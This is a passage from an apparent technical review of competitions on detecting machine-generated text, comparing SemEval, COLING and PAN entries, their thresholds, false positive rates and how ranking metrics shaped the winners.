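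USTC-BUPT, second in English, gave RoBERTa an extra output layer that predicts the domain, and then used it in reverse. In simplified form, each training step changes the encoder's weights by

θ ← θ − η · (∂L_origin/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ).

The minus sign inside the brackets rewards the encoder for making the domain hard to guess, which makes it less likely to rely on clues that work only in one domain, such as Wikipedia. With this change, the detector beat the RoBERTa baseline by about 8 percentage points. The multi-task detector that Voznyuk and colleagues later built for PAN has a plus sign there because they wanted the encoder to recognise the genre.

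Many teams went wrong on the human essays. The published precision and recall, together with the number of essays in each class, give the false positive rates:

| English track | Place | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genaios | 1 | 98.0% | 4.4% | 96.9% |
| AISPACE | 11 | 99.9% | 19.9% | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa baseline | – | 84.0% | 6.6% | 88.5% |
| Sharif-MGTD | 51 | 93.8% | 37.6% | 78.9% |
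| KInIT | 77 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 72.7% |

AISPACE caught almost every generated essay but also flagged a fifth of the student essays. KInIT flagged more than half of the student essays, although it came third in the multilingual track. English texts made up two thirds of the multilingual test, and KInIT classified 95.0% of all texts correctly, so it must have been right on at least 92% of the English ones. The team's two entries therefore probably differed in training or in threshold.

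Ebrahimi, Akhavan Azari and colleagues (2024), in *Sharif-MGTD at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, simply fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on free cloud hardware and scored 78.9%. They report placing 57th of 140 participants, but the organisers' final ranking puts them 51st of 124 teams. They also say their detector recognised human texts well and generated texts poorly, but the official figures indicate the opposite. The organisers' baseline, also a RoBERTa, scored almost ten points higher, so the poor result of this one fine-tuned model is weak evidence against RoBERTa.

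### Encoders or larger decoders?

The teams disagreed about which model to fine-tune. Gu and Meng (team AISPACE) concluded that encoders suit the task better. Spiegel and Macko (team KInIT) named the decoder Mistral-7B as the best single model to fine-tune. A third team, L3i++, found that a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B beat RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa.

Gu and Meng tested no 7B model, so their results can't settle whether encoders outperform decoders. Among the smaller models they compared on Subtask B's development set, T5, an encoder-decoder, trailed with 86.2%, but XLNet-large, which they class as a decoder, matched DeBERTa-large. The evidence favoring encoders over decoders is therefore RoBERTa's lead of 0.7 points, and changing the learning rate alone shifted RoBERTa's score by more than that.

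The development set for Subtask B consisted of peer reviews, a genre missing from the subtask's training set. Gu and Meng filled this gap with training data from Subtask A, so the development set no longer tested their models on unfamiliar text. The added data alone raised RoBERTa-large's score from 73.9% to 90.5%. Their final ensemble averaged the probabilities of four models, each of which did best on at least one class. It scored 99.5% on the development set and 90.9% on the test essays. They give no test score for any single model, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed to their first place.

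Spiegel and Macko did try both kinds of model on the same test texts, those of the multilingual track.

| Model | Type | Test accuracy | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 88.4% | 0.906 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 89.4% | 0.983 |
| Falcon-7B | Decoder | 91.0% | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | Decoder | 90.3% | 0.958 |
| Llama-2-7B | Decoder | 75.9% | 0.740 |

Falcon and Mistral have the highest accuracy, but the much smaller mDeBERTa has the highest AUROC by a comfortable margin. Its AUROC of 0.983 guarantees that some threshold would have given it a balanced accuracy of at least 90.8%, and the best threshold may well have done better. The accuracy column therefore reflects both the models and where their thresholds happened to fall.

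The results for Llama-2-7B suggest that 7B decoders should not be treated as a single group. When Spiegel and Macko retrained it with the development set included and a fifth of the training texts altered to make it more robust, its accuracy rose 13 points to 89.1%. By comparison, the gap between Falcon and mDeBERTa was 1.6 points. L3i++, which preferred Llama-2-7B to the other models it tried, scored 92.9% in this track.

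In the official rankings, AISPACE, which used encoders, beat L3i++ by 90.9% to 83.1% in Subtask B and by 90.5% to 85.8% in the English track. Its lead in Subtask B can't be credited to encoders alone, since AISPACE also used an ensemble and the added training data. Unibuc-NLP, the runner-up, had added the same data. None of these results supports a general rule about architecture, because the teams differed in task, languages, training data and tuning, and the one comparison that used the same test texts produced a different result for each metric.

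### A threshold that would have won

KInIT's submitted ensemble scored 95.0%, one point behind the winner. Spiegel and Macko report that it placed fourth, but the final ranking lists it third. After the deadline, once the test labels were published, they found that detectors they had already trained could have come first.

The simplest case is a single model, the version of Mistral-7B that they had trained on both the training and development sets. Its accuracy on the test texts was 92.7%, which would have put it fifth. When they counted a text as generated only if the model gave it a probability of exactly 1, accuracy rose to 96.8%, above the winner's 96.0%. The AUROC stayed at 0.971 because changing the threshold does not change the model's weights or the order of its scores.

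In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the output layer's probability p to exactly 1 once the raw score z passes about 17, although mathematically p stays below 1 for every finite z. The new rule therefore required a much higher raw score than a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. Printed probabilities stop showing differences between scores well before z reaches 17.

A higher threshold can only remove flags, so the improvement must have come from clearing human texts that the model had wrongly flagged. The net gain was about 1,700 correct verdicts among 42,300 texts.

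The best result, 97.1%, came from an ensemble. Spiegel and Macko took the Falcon and Mistral models from their actual submission, applied the threshold of 1.0 to both, and combined them with Binoculars, which kept its separate thresholds for each language.

A sensible team probably would not have submitted this ensemble, because it scored 86.7% on the development set and the one KInIT did submit scored 90.4%. The single Mistral scored 99.8% there, but it had trained on those texts, and Spiegel and Macko reasonably suspected overfitting. They acknowledge that the new threshold may have succeeded by coincidence and want to see the result repeated on independent data. Other teams might also have gained by choosing a threshold with the answers in hand, so this result doesn't show that KInIT had the best detector. But the top three teams were within one point of each other, and changing the threshold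 moved one model's accuracy by four points, so we can't tell much from the accuracy ranking about which of the three had the best model.

### COLING 2025: most teams lose to the baseline

Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, report on the successor to SemEval's task, held at COLING. They merged three existing collections into a training set of 610,767 English texts and another of 674,083 texts in several languages. The English test set had 73,941 texts, and the multilingual one had 151,425 in 15 languages, six of which were absent from the training data. Participants again could not use outside training data. The main metric was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for generated and human texts.

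As baselines, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and XLM-RoBERTa for the multilingual track. Their accuracy fell at each step away from the training data:

| Texts | RoBERTa, English | XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, a random share of the same collections | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Second development set, from other collections | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Test set | 74.9% | 74.7% |

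Most teams scored below the baselines. In English, 22 of 36 entries fell short of the baseline's macro-F1 of 73.4, and in the multilingual track, 18 of the 25 ranked teams fell short of 74.2. The baselines were standard encoders trained for three passes with ordinary settings, which means that much of the teams' work on cleverer designs did not improve results on unfamiliar text.

Advacheck won the English task with a score of 83.07. It trained DeBERTa-v3-base to predict a text's domain as well as whether it was generated, which beat training on detection alone in the team's own tests. The model is an earlier relative of the PAN detector by Voznyuk and colleagues. Unibuc-NLP came second with 83.01, though its accuracy was higher than Advacheck's, 83.3% against 83.1%. It had fine-tuned both an encoder and a small decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fraunhofer SIT came third with 82.80, using RoBERTa-base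 with adapters.

The top three teams in English did not use ensembles. Ensembles came fourth, sixth, seventh and ninth, all above the baseline. They did better in the multilingual track. Grape, which trained an ensemble on top of small fine-tuned language models, won with 79.2, compared with 75.6 for second place. Ensembles from Nota AI and LuxVeri came third and fourth.

### How the mix of test texts affected first place

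The English test set combined four kinds of text in very unequal numbers, and accuracy on each kind changes the picture of who won.

| Test texts | Advacheck (1st) | Unibuc-NLP (2nd) | Baseline | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,700 IELTS essays | 89.9% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 54.0% |
| 22,777 peer reviews | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 57.8% |
| 22,978 texts from CUDRT (news, theses and others) | 67.1% | 75.9% | 72.1% | 56.4% |
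| 3,486 texts from MixSet (emails, blogs, speeches and others) | 48.0% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 82.3% |
| Average of the four | 75.6% | 79.8% | 72.4% | 62.6% |

Advacheck did worse than the baseline on CUDRT and MixSet. Its entire lead over the baseline came from essays for IELTS, an English exam for non-native speakers. Only six teams classified more than 75% of these essays correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that they were hard because the student essays in the training data came from native speakers. If each kind of text had counted equally, Unibuc-NLP would have come first by accuracy and Advacheck sixth.

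The last-placed team had the best score on MixSet, 82.3%, which puzzled the organisers. One explanation is that its program labelled almost every text as generated. A program that did this for every text would score 82.8% on MixSet, where human texts are scarce, and 53.9% on the IELTS essays, and the team's scores are almost identical to these.

Grape's multilingual win depends on the weighting too. Chinese and Russian supplied 60% of the test texts and account for nearly all of its lead over the baseline. Among the six unfamiliar languages, Grape beat the baseline only in Vietnamese and Norwegian, and in Kazakh it scored 55.5% to the baseline's 82.8%. If all 15 languages are weighted equally, Grape averages 76.4%, the baseline 77.1% and LuxVeri 78.1%. Grape is still the better choice for detecting generated text in Chinese, but there is little reason to prefer it for an unpredictable mixture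 of languages.

A language can be difficult for detectors even if it was in their training data. Italian was the surprise language at SemEval, and KInIT's ensemble did better on it than on any other. At COLING, the training data included Italian, yet most teams scored exactly 52.9% on it, which suggests that their detectors put all the Italian texts in the same class.

### The Counter Turing Test and the ceiling

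A competition can become too easy when its test set contains only domains and generators from the training data. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which the human texts were New York Times articles and six generators wrote counterparts to them. The organisers divided this collection into training, validation and test sets, so the test texts came from the same newspaper and the same six generators as the training texts. The COLING task on RAID, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues), also used only domains and generators from the training data.

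Eleven teams submitted results. The winner, Sarang, reached an F1 of 1.0000 with an ensemble of DeBERTa models trained on deliberately noisy data. Dakiet, which fine-tuned BART-large, got 0.9999, a difference of about one text in the test set of 10,963. Tesla came third with 0.9962, using boosted decision trees on word frequencies and hand-made measures of style, complexity and emotion. Because Tesla's detector scored within half a percentage point of perfect, we can't tell from the ranking whether fine-tuning a language model was worthwhile, let alone whether an ensemble was.

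The official baseline scored only 0.53, which makes these scores look more impressive than they are. It has a language model paraphrase each text and counts the edits, on the theory that a model changes generated text less than human text. Roy and colleagues tried several thresholds on the same edit counts. The threshold used for the official baseline gave 0.53, and another gave 0.85.

Teams still differed widely in how well they identified which model had generated a text. Sarang led with 0.953, Tesla overtook Dakiet by 0.922 to 0.908, and the last team scored 0.187. But identifying the generator is a different skill from detecting generated text, as AISPACE's first place in SemEval's Subtask B and eleventh in its English track had already suggested.

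Plain human-or-machine detection has not reached this ceiling everywhere. *AbjadGenEval* (Ezzini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 20 teams in a 2026 competition on Arabic and Urdu news articles reached an F1 of 0.93 in Arabic and 0.89 in Urdu.

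## The PAN competitions of 2025 and 2026

At PAN in 2025, a single fine-tuned decoder beat 23 other entries by a wide margin, while most of the others did no better than a classifier that counts words. A year later the organisers ran the same detector on new texts against new entrants, and two teams narrowly beat it. The choice of average and threshold also affects the rankings more at PAN than in other competitions.

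### The 2025 test

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task than PAN's first competition of this kind. In 2024 detectors received pairs containing exactly one human text and only had to pick the more human of the two, whereas in 2025 they had to judge each text on its own. Twenty-four teams submitted sealed software, and PAN, unlike SemEval and COLING, let them train on outside data.

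The human texts were fiction, news and essays. The fiction consisted of passages of 500 to 700 words from nineteenth-century English novels, and the news consisted of American articles from 2021. The essays came from two older studies in which volunteers submitted samples of their writing and then described their neighbourhood. Some had to hide their style in the description, which let the organisers check whether detectors mistake unnatural human prose for generated text.

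For the essays and novels, GPT-4o summarised each human text, and 14 models, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, wrote new texts from the summaries, so the human and generated texts covered similar topics. Teams received 23,707 training texts and 3,589 validation texts. The test had about 1,600 human and 3,800 generated texts. It included texts by OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which the organisers had kept out of the training data. The organisers disguised other generated texts in the test by asking the generator for an unusual style or by running the finished text through a paraphrasing program. ELOQUENT, a partner workshop, contributed texts that five more teams had designed to escape detection.

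The organisers split the test set into 11 subsets by the source of the text and how it was disguised, computed PAN's five measures on each, and averaged the results over the subsets.

### One decoder ahead of the field

| Place | Team | Method | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Macko | Qwen3-14B fine-tuned with QLoRA | 0.989 |
| 2 | Valdez-Valenzuela | Neural network on graphs of sentence grammar | 0.929 |
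| 3 | Liu | Ensemble of Qwen and ModernBERT | 0.928 |
| 4 | Seeliger | Correlations between words and documents | 0.925 |
| 5 | Voznyuk | Multi-task DeBERTa | 0.924 |
| 6 | Yang | BERT trained with genre information | 0.923 |
| 7 | Zaidi | BERT-base | 0.922 |
| – | Baseline | Support vector machine on word frequencies | 0.922 |
| 10 | Marchitan | Vote of four classifiers on Qwen vectors | 0.916 |
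| 11 | Teja | DeBERTa with gated experts | 0.914 |
| 13 | Jimeno-Gonzalez | Stack of three classifiers on style and word counts | 0.901 |
| 16 | Ostrower | Boosted trees on Binoculars, word frequencies and BERT vectors | 0.891 |
| 18 | Pudasaini | Ensemble of fine-tuned language models | 0.891 |
| 19 | Sun | Vote of five classifiers on style and entropy | 0.890 |
| – | Baseline | Binoculars with Llama 3.1 | 0.863 |
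| – | Baseline | Text compression | 0.790 |

The winner led by 0.060. Places 2 to 9 were within 0.007 of each other, so their order is only weak evidence about which methods are better. The word-frequency baseline, which uses only 1,000 words and short phrases, scored 0.922, level with ninth place.

Only one ensemble, Liu's, beat this baseline. It combined two fine-tuned models of different types and was trained with added paraphrases of the human texts. Several lower-ranked ensembles combined small classifiers that all used the same features, so the classifiers probably made many of the same errors. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of using an ensemble, because the teams also differed in their models and training data. Single fine-tuned encoders had mixed results too, taking places 5 to 7 but also 21, 23 and 24.

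### The winner's recipe

Macko avoided an ensemble and focused on the training data and the choice of model. Macko relied on MIX2k to choose the model, but took no training texts from it. MIX2k is a collection of 2,000 texts from 18 existing labelled datasets, covering seven languages and 75 generators. Macko first fine-tuned five models on PAN's training set and compared their average scores on PAN's five measures.

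| Detector | PAN validation texts | MIX2k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.999 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.999 | 0.632 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.978 | 0.582 |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.877 | 0.643 |
| Final detector, mdok | 0.998 | 0.696 |

The five models' scores on the validation texts differed by less than 0.002, too little to choose between them. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B tied for the best score, but Qwen3-8B came last on MIX2k. Size was a poor guide too, since the smallest model came second there. Macko chose Qwen3-14B because it did best on the outside texts.

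Macko then trained that model again on the training and validation texts together. A small share of these texts had character-level changes that can disrupt detectors. Such changes make the tokeniser split words into unfamiliar pieces, so a detector trained on them may rely less on exact sequences of tokens. Macko saved several versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on MIX2k. The mdok score in the validation column means little, because the detector was trained on the validation texts.

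The MIX2k result also somewhat overstates mdok's accuracy, because the same texts were used to choose the model and to test it. Even so, mdok, which was nearly perfect in PAN's test, classified only 70% of these texts from other sources correctly, against 65% for the unaltered Qwen3-14B and 64% for Binoculars.

Bevendorff and colleagues credit Macko's win to the altered training texts and the selection on outside data. That is plausible, but Macko also added the validation texts and used a much larger model than the BERT and DeBERTa entries. No experiment removes these four elements one at a time, so the margin of 0.060 can only be attributed to their combination.

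### From validation to test

Most teams had expected to do far better. Marchitan and colleagues reported an F1 of around 99.4% for their voting ensemble on the validation texts. Their best entry got 90.5% in the official test and came tenth. Other entries fell in the same way:

| Detector | Mean on validation texts | Mean in the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Voznyuk | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| Marchitan | 0.995 | 0.916 |
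| Pudasaini | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Compression baseline | 0.786 | 0.790 |

The scores of the four trained detectors fell by between 0.056 and 0.098, while those of the two that do not learn from labelled texts barely changed. Training still helped, since all four scored higher than Binoculars, but their lead was much smaller than in validation.

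The validation texts were also a poor guide to which material would be hard in the official test. On those texts, the detector built by Marchitan and colleagues mainly mistook machine-written fiction for human work, especially fiction by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. In the official test, fiction was among the easiest material for the entrants as a whole, and they had the most trouble with the disguised essays and the ELOQUENT texts.

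The detectors' errors were nearly all machine texts mistaken for human writing. Most detectors still recognised volunteers' texts as human when the volunteers had hidden their personal style. On ten sets of ELOQUENT texts, however, the average detector missed between 8% and 62.5%. Texts by o1 were not especially hard to detect, although the organisers had earlier found them much harder for detectors trained on other models' texts. They suggest that GPT-4.5 texts in the training data may have helped, or that 300 texts were too few to show the problem. Here, a change of style evidently hindered detection more than a new generator did.

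### How the averaging works

Every subset counts equally toward the score, so a text in a small subset has more weight than one in a large subset. The plain fiction subset has 1,837 texts and the paraphrased fiction subset has 100, so one paraphrased passage counts as much as about 18 plain ones. Equal weighting is sound because the large, easy fiction subset would otherwise dominate the score. But four of the 11 subsets contain no human texts, so a program that flags every text as generated gets a perfect score on them.

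A program that labels every text as generated would be right on about 70% of the test texts, because about 70% of them are generated. Its accuracy averaged over the subsets would be higher, at 85%.

The RoBERTa detector by Huang and colleagues flagged every human text and missed no generated one. Its mean score of 0.870 put it 21st, ahead of three teams and of Binoculars. Its AUROC was 0.864, so its scores did help separate human from generated text, but they all fell on the same side of 0.5. A teacher could not have used it at that threshold, yet it ranked above detectors that clear most human writers.

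### The 2025 ranking by false alarms

PAN published each detector's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) but did not use them directly in the ranking. Sorting by FPR gives a different order. The table shows the first 11 places, one lower entry and two baselines.

| Detector | FPR | FNR | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.5% | 12.0% | 3 |
| Teja | 0.5% | 12.9% | 11 |
| Macko | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1 |
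| Marchitan | 1.1% | 14.2% | 10 |
| Yang | 1.8% | 12.2% | 6 |
| Valdez-Valenzuela | 2.0% | 10.7% | 2 |
| Voznyuk | 3.5% | 10.7% | 5 |
| bohan-li | 5.2% | 11.5% | 9 |
| Zaidi | 6.2% | 11.5% | 7 |
| Seeliger | 8.2% | 10.3% | 4 |
| hello-world | 10.6% | 9.3% | 8 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 10.6% | 9.3% | – |
| Binoculars baseline | 26.3% | 17.3% | – |
| Huang | 100% | 0% | 21 |

Seeliger's detector drops from fourth place to fourteenth among the 24 teams, and Teja's rises from eleventh to a tie for first. If 10% of the essays a teacher received were generated and these rates held, about 95% of the flags from Teja's detector would be correct, but only 55% of those from Seeliger's. Macko's detector does well in both rankings. It flagged about as few human texts as the most conservative entries but missed far fewer generated ones.

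The smallest differences in FPR are not meaningful. The rate is an average over the seven subsets that contain human texts, and the ELOQUENT subset has only 22 of these texts. Wrongly flagging one of them raises the average by 0.65 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the three lowest rates.

Those 22 texts also caused many false alarms, with the average detector flagging 15% of them. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this to just two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts out of 22 can account for at most 9 of those 15 percentage points, and Huang's detector flagged all 22.

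The rate for Binoculars reflects the organisers' decision to set its threshold for high accuracy on the validation texts, although Hans and colleagues had designed the method for a very low FPR.

The hello-world entry matches the word-frequency baseline on every published figure, so it is almost certainly a copy. The organisers count eight teams above that baseline, but there are seven without this entry.

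Macko's detector missed 42% of the machine-paraphrased texts, but no other disguise affected it. The organisers advise caution about this result because the paraphrasing program often damaged the text, leaving runs of stray punctuation and sometimes near-random words. The problem is not visible in the detector's average FNR, which was only 1.8%. That low average also implies that most of the missed paraphrases were essays, because paraphrased fiction is a separate subset, and missing 42% of it would alone have added 3.8 points to the average.

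Lower 2025 scores for the same teams are still in circulation because the organisers made an error in scoring the ELOQUENT subset. The error reduced every system's result in PAN's general overview for that year and in an early draft of the detailed overview. The organisers later corrected it.

### Six kinds of mixed authorship

People often write together with a model, and PAN's second task in 2025 asked for more than a yes or no. Detectors had to put each text into one of six classes:

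- written entirely by a person
- written by a person, then polished by a model
- written by a model, then revised by a model to seem human
- begun by a person and continued by a model
- deeply mixed, with human and machine passages
- written by a model, then edited by a person

The six classes did not include unaltered machine text. The organisers assembled 288,918 training texts, 72,661 development texts and 140,756 test texts, mostly from existing datasets. They did not allow outside training data for this task. They ranked the teams by macro-recall, the share of each class that a detector labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Random guessing would score about 17%.

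| Place | Team | Method | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Macko | Qwen3-4B fine-tuned with QLoRA | 64.5% | 0.65 | 74.1% |
| 2 | Bohan Li | DeBERTa-v3-base with rebalanced classes | 61.7% | 0.62 | 69.3% |
| 3 | Advacheck | Multi-task DeBERTa | 60.2% | 0.61 | 69.0% |
| – | Baseline | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 0.48 | 57.1% |

Macko also won this task, but by less than three points, and the winning system mislabelled on average more than a third of the texts in each class. The second-placed DeBERTa-v3-base is far smaller than Macko's model, which has 4 billion weights, so the extra size improved the score only slightly.

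The classes describe how a text was written, and different processes can produce nearly the same text. A human draft that a model has thoroughly polished may look much like a text that a model continued from a few human sentences. Schnell's limit on error-free detection therefore applies here too.

The mix of classes also changed between the datasets. Texts begun by a person and continued by a model made up 4% of the training set, 51% of the development set and 16% of the test set. The test set had only 2,557 human-edited machine texts, and because macro-recall weights every class equally, each of them counted as much as 17 machine-polished texts.

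Marchitan and colleagues attributed their detector's failures to unfamiliar sources. The detector, which used a frozen RoBERTa, had a macro-F1 of 0.59 on the development set. It mislabelled 97% of the continued texts from one collection that was missing from the training data. It also labelled 11,793 texts continued by Llama 2, which was also missing from the training data, as human writing polished by a model. Leaving out the missing collection raised the development score to 0.84, but the test score was only 0.43, below the baseline.

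Four teams accidentally submitted answers with misaligned text numbers, which affected the results more than any of the methods did. Each team scored about 33%. After the organisers corrected the numbering, team lza's score rose from 32.9% to 60.6%, which would have earned third place, but the official ranking kept the original scores.

### PAN 2026: a narrow win over last year's champion

Bevendorff and colleagues dropped the six-way task for 2026 but continued the contest that tests detectors on disguised texts. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) announced that the generators would imitate specific human authors and that the test would include new models and unknown disguises. The genres stayed the same.

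Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, gives the final ranking. The organisers had added mdok, the 2025 winner, as a baseline.

| Measure | suspiciously-coherent (1st) | DACTYL (2nd) | plagiarism-detector-com (3rd) | mdok, 2025 winner | dsgt-pan-26 (4th) | writerslogic-inc (7th) | Zero-knowledge baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.887 | 0.728 |
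| AUROC | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.891 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.856 |
| C@1 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.749 |
| Brier complement | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.749 |
| F0.5u | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.961 | 0.899 | 0.788 |

The winners were Zuzanna Antoszewska, Natalia Maria Bryła and Alexandra Victoria Szczerba. The conference programme (PAN, 2026) lists their talk as "We stacked two Qwens and hoped for the best", which suggests a stacked ensemble of two Qwen models. If so, the ensemble beat the previous year's single Qwen by 0.007. This gap is too small to credit to stacking, since the two systems may also differ in training data and model size.

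Each of the top four detectors leads on a different measure: the winner on F1 and C@1, DACTYL on the Brier score, plagiarism-detector-com on AUROC, and mdok on F0.5u. A different choice of measures could easily have changed their order.

The table also allows an estimate of the false alarms. The zero-knowledge baseline has exactly the scores of a program that flags everything in a single pool of texts of which 74.9% are generated. This suggests that the organisers did not average over subsets in 2026. For a detector that never abstains, F1 and F0.5u then determine the precision P and the true positive rate R:

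1/P = (1/F0.5 − 0.4/F1) ÷ 0.6,  1/R = 2/F1 − 1/P.

With π = 0.749 as the share of generated texts, the false positive rate follows:

FPR = π·R·(1/P − 1) ÷ (1 − π).

| Detector | Estimated FPR | Estimated FNR |
|---|---|---|
| suspiciously-coherent | 5% | 3% |
| DACTYL | 11% | 1% |
| mdok, 2025 winner | under 1% | 7% |
| dsgt-pan-26 | under 1% | 17% |
| writerslogic-inc | 31% | 9% |

The accuracies implied by these rates are within about 0.001 of the published C@1 values, which supports the estimates. The calculation does not work for plagiarism-detector-com, whose scores suggest that it abstained on some texts.

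By this estimate, the two teams that overtook mdok caught more generated texts but also flagged many more human ones. Three quarters of the texts in this test were generated, so the extra detections raised accuracy and F1 by more than the extra false alarms lowered them. If only 10% of texts were generated, about 68% of the winner's flags and half of DACTYL's would be correct, compared with more than 90% of mdok's. For a teacher worried about false accusations, mdok, the 2025 winner, would still have been the better choice at these thresholds.

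### How calibration lifted DACTYL to second place

Thorat trained two encoders, DeBERTa-v3-large and ModernBERT-large, on about 1.17 million texts from three datasets. Five very small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, had first voted on which texts to keep. They rejected texts that they misclassified with high confidence, since these might be mislabelled or atypical. Thorat trained the encoders with a loss based on AUROC, which puts less emphasis on where the scores lie between 0 and 1.

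Thorat then corrected ModernBERT's scores with MCGrad, a calibration method. MCGrad learned the correction from 25,938 texts, using ModernBERT's score and the uncertainty of three of the small classifiers.

| Detector | PAN 2025 test | PAN 2026 test | ELOQUENT 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.977 | 0.882 | 0.877 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| ModernBERT-large with MCGrad | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.911 |

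DeBERTa was the best of the three on the 2025 texts and the worst on those of 2026. Its ability to rank texts barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.987 in 2025 and 0.989 in 2026. But at the fixed threshold of 0.5, the same calculation as above shows that in 2026 it missed about 27% of the generated texts and flagged almost no human ones, while ModernBERT missed about 1% and flagged about 20% of the human ones. Averaging the two models might have cancelled some of these errors, but Thorat does not report doing this.

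Calibration roughly halved ModernBERT's false alarms and raised its mean score from 0.960 to 0.974. AUROC slipped from 0.994 to 0.993, so the whole gain came from better-placed scores rather than better ranking. The same correction lowered the mean on the ELOQUENT texts, which Thorat lists separately from the main test, and it helped on only six of 12 other test sets.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) shows even more plainly how much the last step can matter. The system stacks a DeBERTa model, boosted decision trees that use 44 measures of style, and a classifier that uses word and character sequences. Condrey submitted 11 configurations that drew on the same trained parts but differed in which ones they included, how they combined them and how they treated scores near 0.5. The best configuration had a mean of 0.887 and came seventh. Another had a mean of 0.603, although its AUROC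 was almost the same (0.880, compared with 0.891 for the best).

The best configuration flagged about 31% of the human texts by the estimate above, although Condrey calls its results "exceptionally balanced" because its published measures all lie close together. Its precision was still about 90%, because human texts were only a quarter of the test. The same configuration scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts, apparently in AUROC, which would not have predicted seventh place a year later.

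## One fine-tuned model against ensembles of 6 and 21

PAN's rankings could not isolate the effect of combining detectors, but Gromadzki and colleagues built single models and ensembles from one corpus and tested them on the same 358,000 texts. Their best single model classified 99.6% of tokens correctly, while an ensemble of six detectors classified 80.6% of texts correctly and an ensemble of 21 classified only 71.3%. This is strong evidence against one way of combining detectors, but not against others.

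### The corpus and the classifier

The 6.8 million human texts, about 1 billion tokens in total, come from ten public datasets that include blogs, student essays, newspaper comments, Reddit posts, tweets and short stories. Gromadzki and colleagues had 21 generators write 13.5 million counterparts, totaling 1.9 billion tokens. Twenty of the generators are open models from five families (Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon), with 3 to 72 billion weights. The other is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Each prompt supplied either a human text to imitate or details such as a headline and keywords, so the human and generated texts cover similar topics.

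The test set has 100 million tokens. Half are from human texts, and the other half is split equally among the generators. The set is balanced by tokens rather than by number of texts, and the published scores imply that about 54% of the texts are generated.

All the detectors use the design described earlier, a frozen language model with an output layer that scores each token. With h_t for the vector at token t and h_T for the vector at the last token, the score is

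p_t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t)),  z_t = w₁·h_t + w₂·h_T + b.

Gromadzki and colleagues call their method fine-tuning, but they trained only w₁, w₂ and b. To judge a whole text, they average p_t over its tokens and compare the result with 0.5.

They trained this layer for three different jobs:

- Sixteen general detectors learned to separate human text from the text of all 21 generators.
- Twenty single-generator detectors each learned to recognise the text of the very model they were built on. Phi-4, trained to recognise GPT-4.1 nano, completed the ensemble of 21, because OpenAI does not publish that model's weights.
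- Five family detectors each learned to recognise text from any model in their own family. With the same GPT-4.1 nano detector they form the ensemble of six.

The single-generator design is based on the hypothesis that the weights that give a model its style also make it the best detector of that style.

### The results

For comparison, Gromadzki and colleagues also ran an outside detector, Desklib's *ai-text-detector-v1.01*, a DeBERTa-v3-large model that its developer had fine-tuned on other data. They do not report false positive rates, but these follow from the balanced accuracy and the TPR:

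FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × balanced accuracy.

For the ensemble of 21, that is 1 + 0.988 − 2 × 0.687 = 0.614.

| Detector | Total weights | Accuracy | TPR | Derived FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, best of 16 general detectors (per token) | 14.7 billion | 99.6% | 99.3% | about 0.2% |
| Desklib's DeBERTa (per text) | 0.43 billion | 88.0% | 96.2% | 22% |
| Six detectors, mostly by family (per text) | 69 billion | 80.6% | 96.1% | 38% |
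| 21 single-generator detectors (per text) | 416 billion | 71.3% | 98.8% | 61% |

The ensemble of 21 missed almost no generated text, but it flagged roughly 100,000 of the 164,000 human texts. If a tenth of the texts a teacher received were generated, only about 15% of its flags would be correct, compared with 10% if texts were flagged at random.

Phi-4 ranked first among the sixteen general detectors, but its lead means little because all sixteen scored between 99.3% and 99.6%. Frozen models of almost any size already separated these two classes of text nearly perfectly, and larger models did not consistently score higher. The Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all scored 99.3%.

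### How false alarms add up

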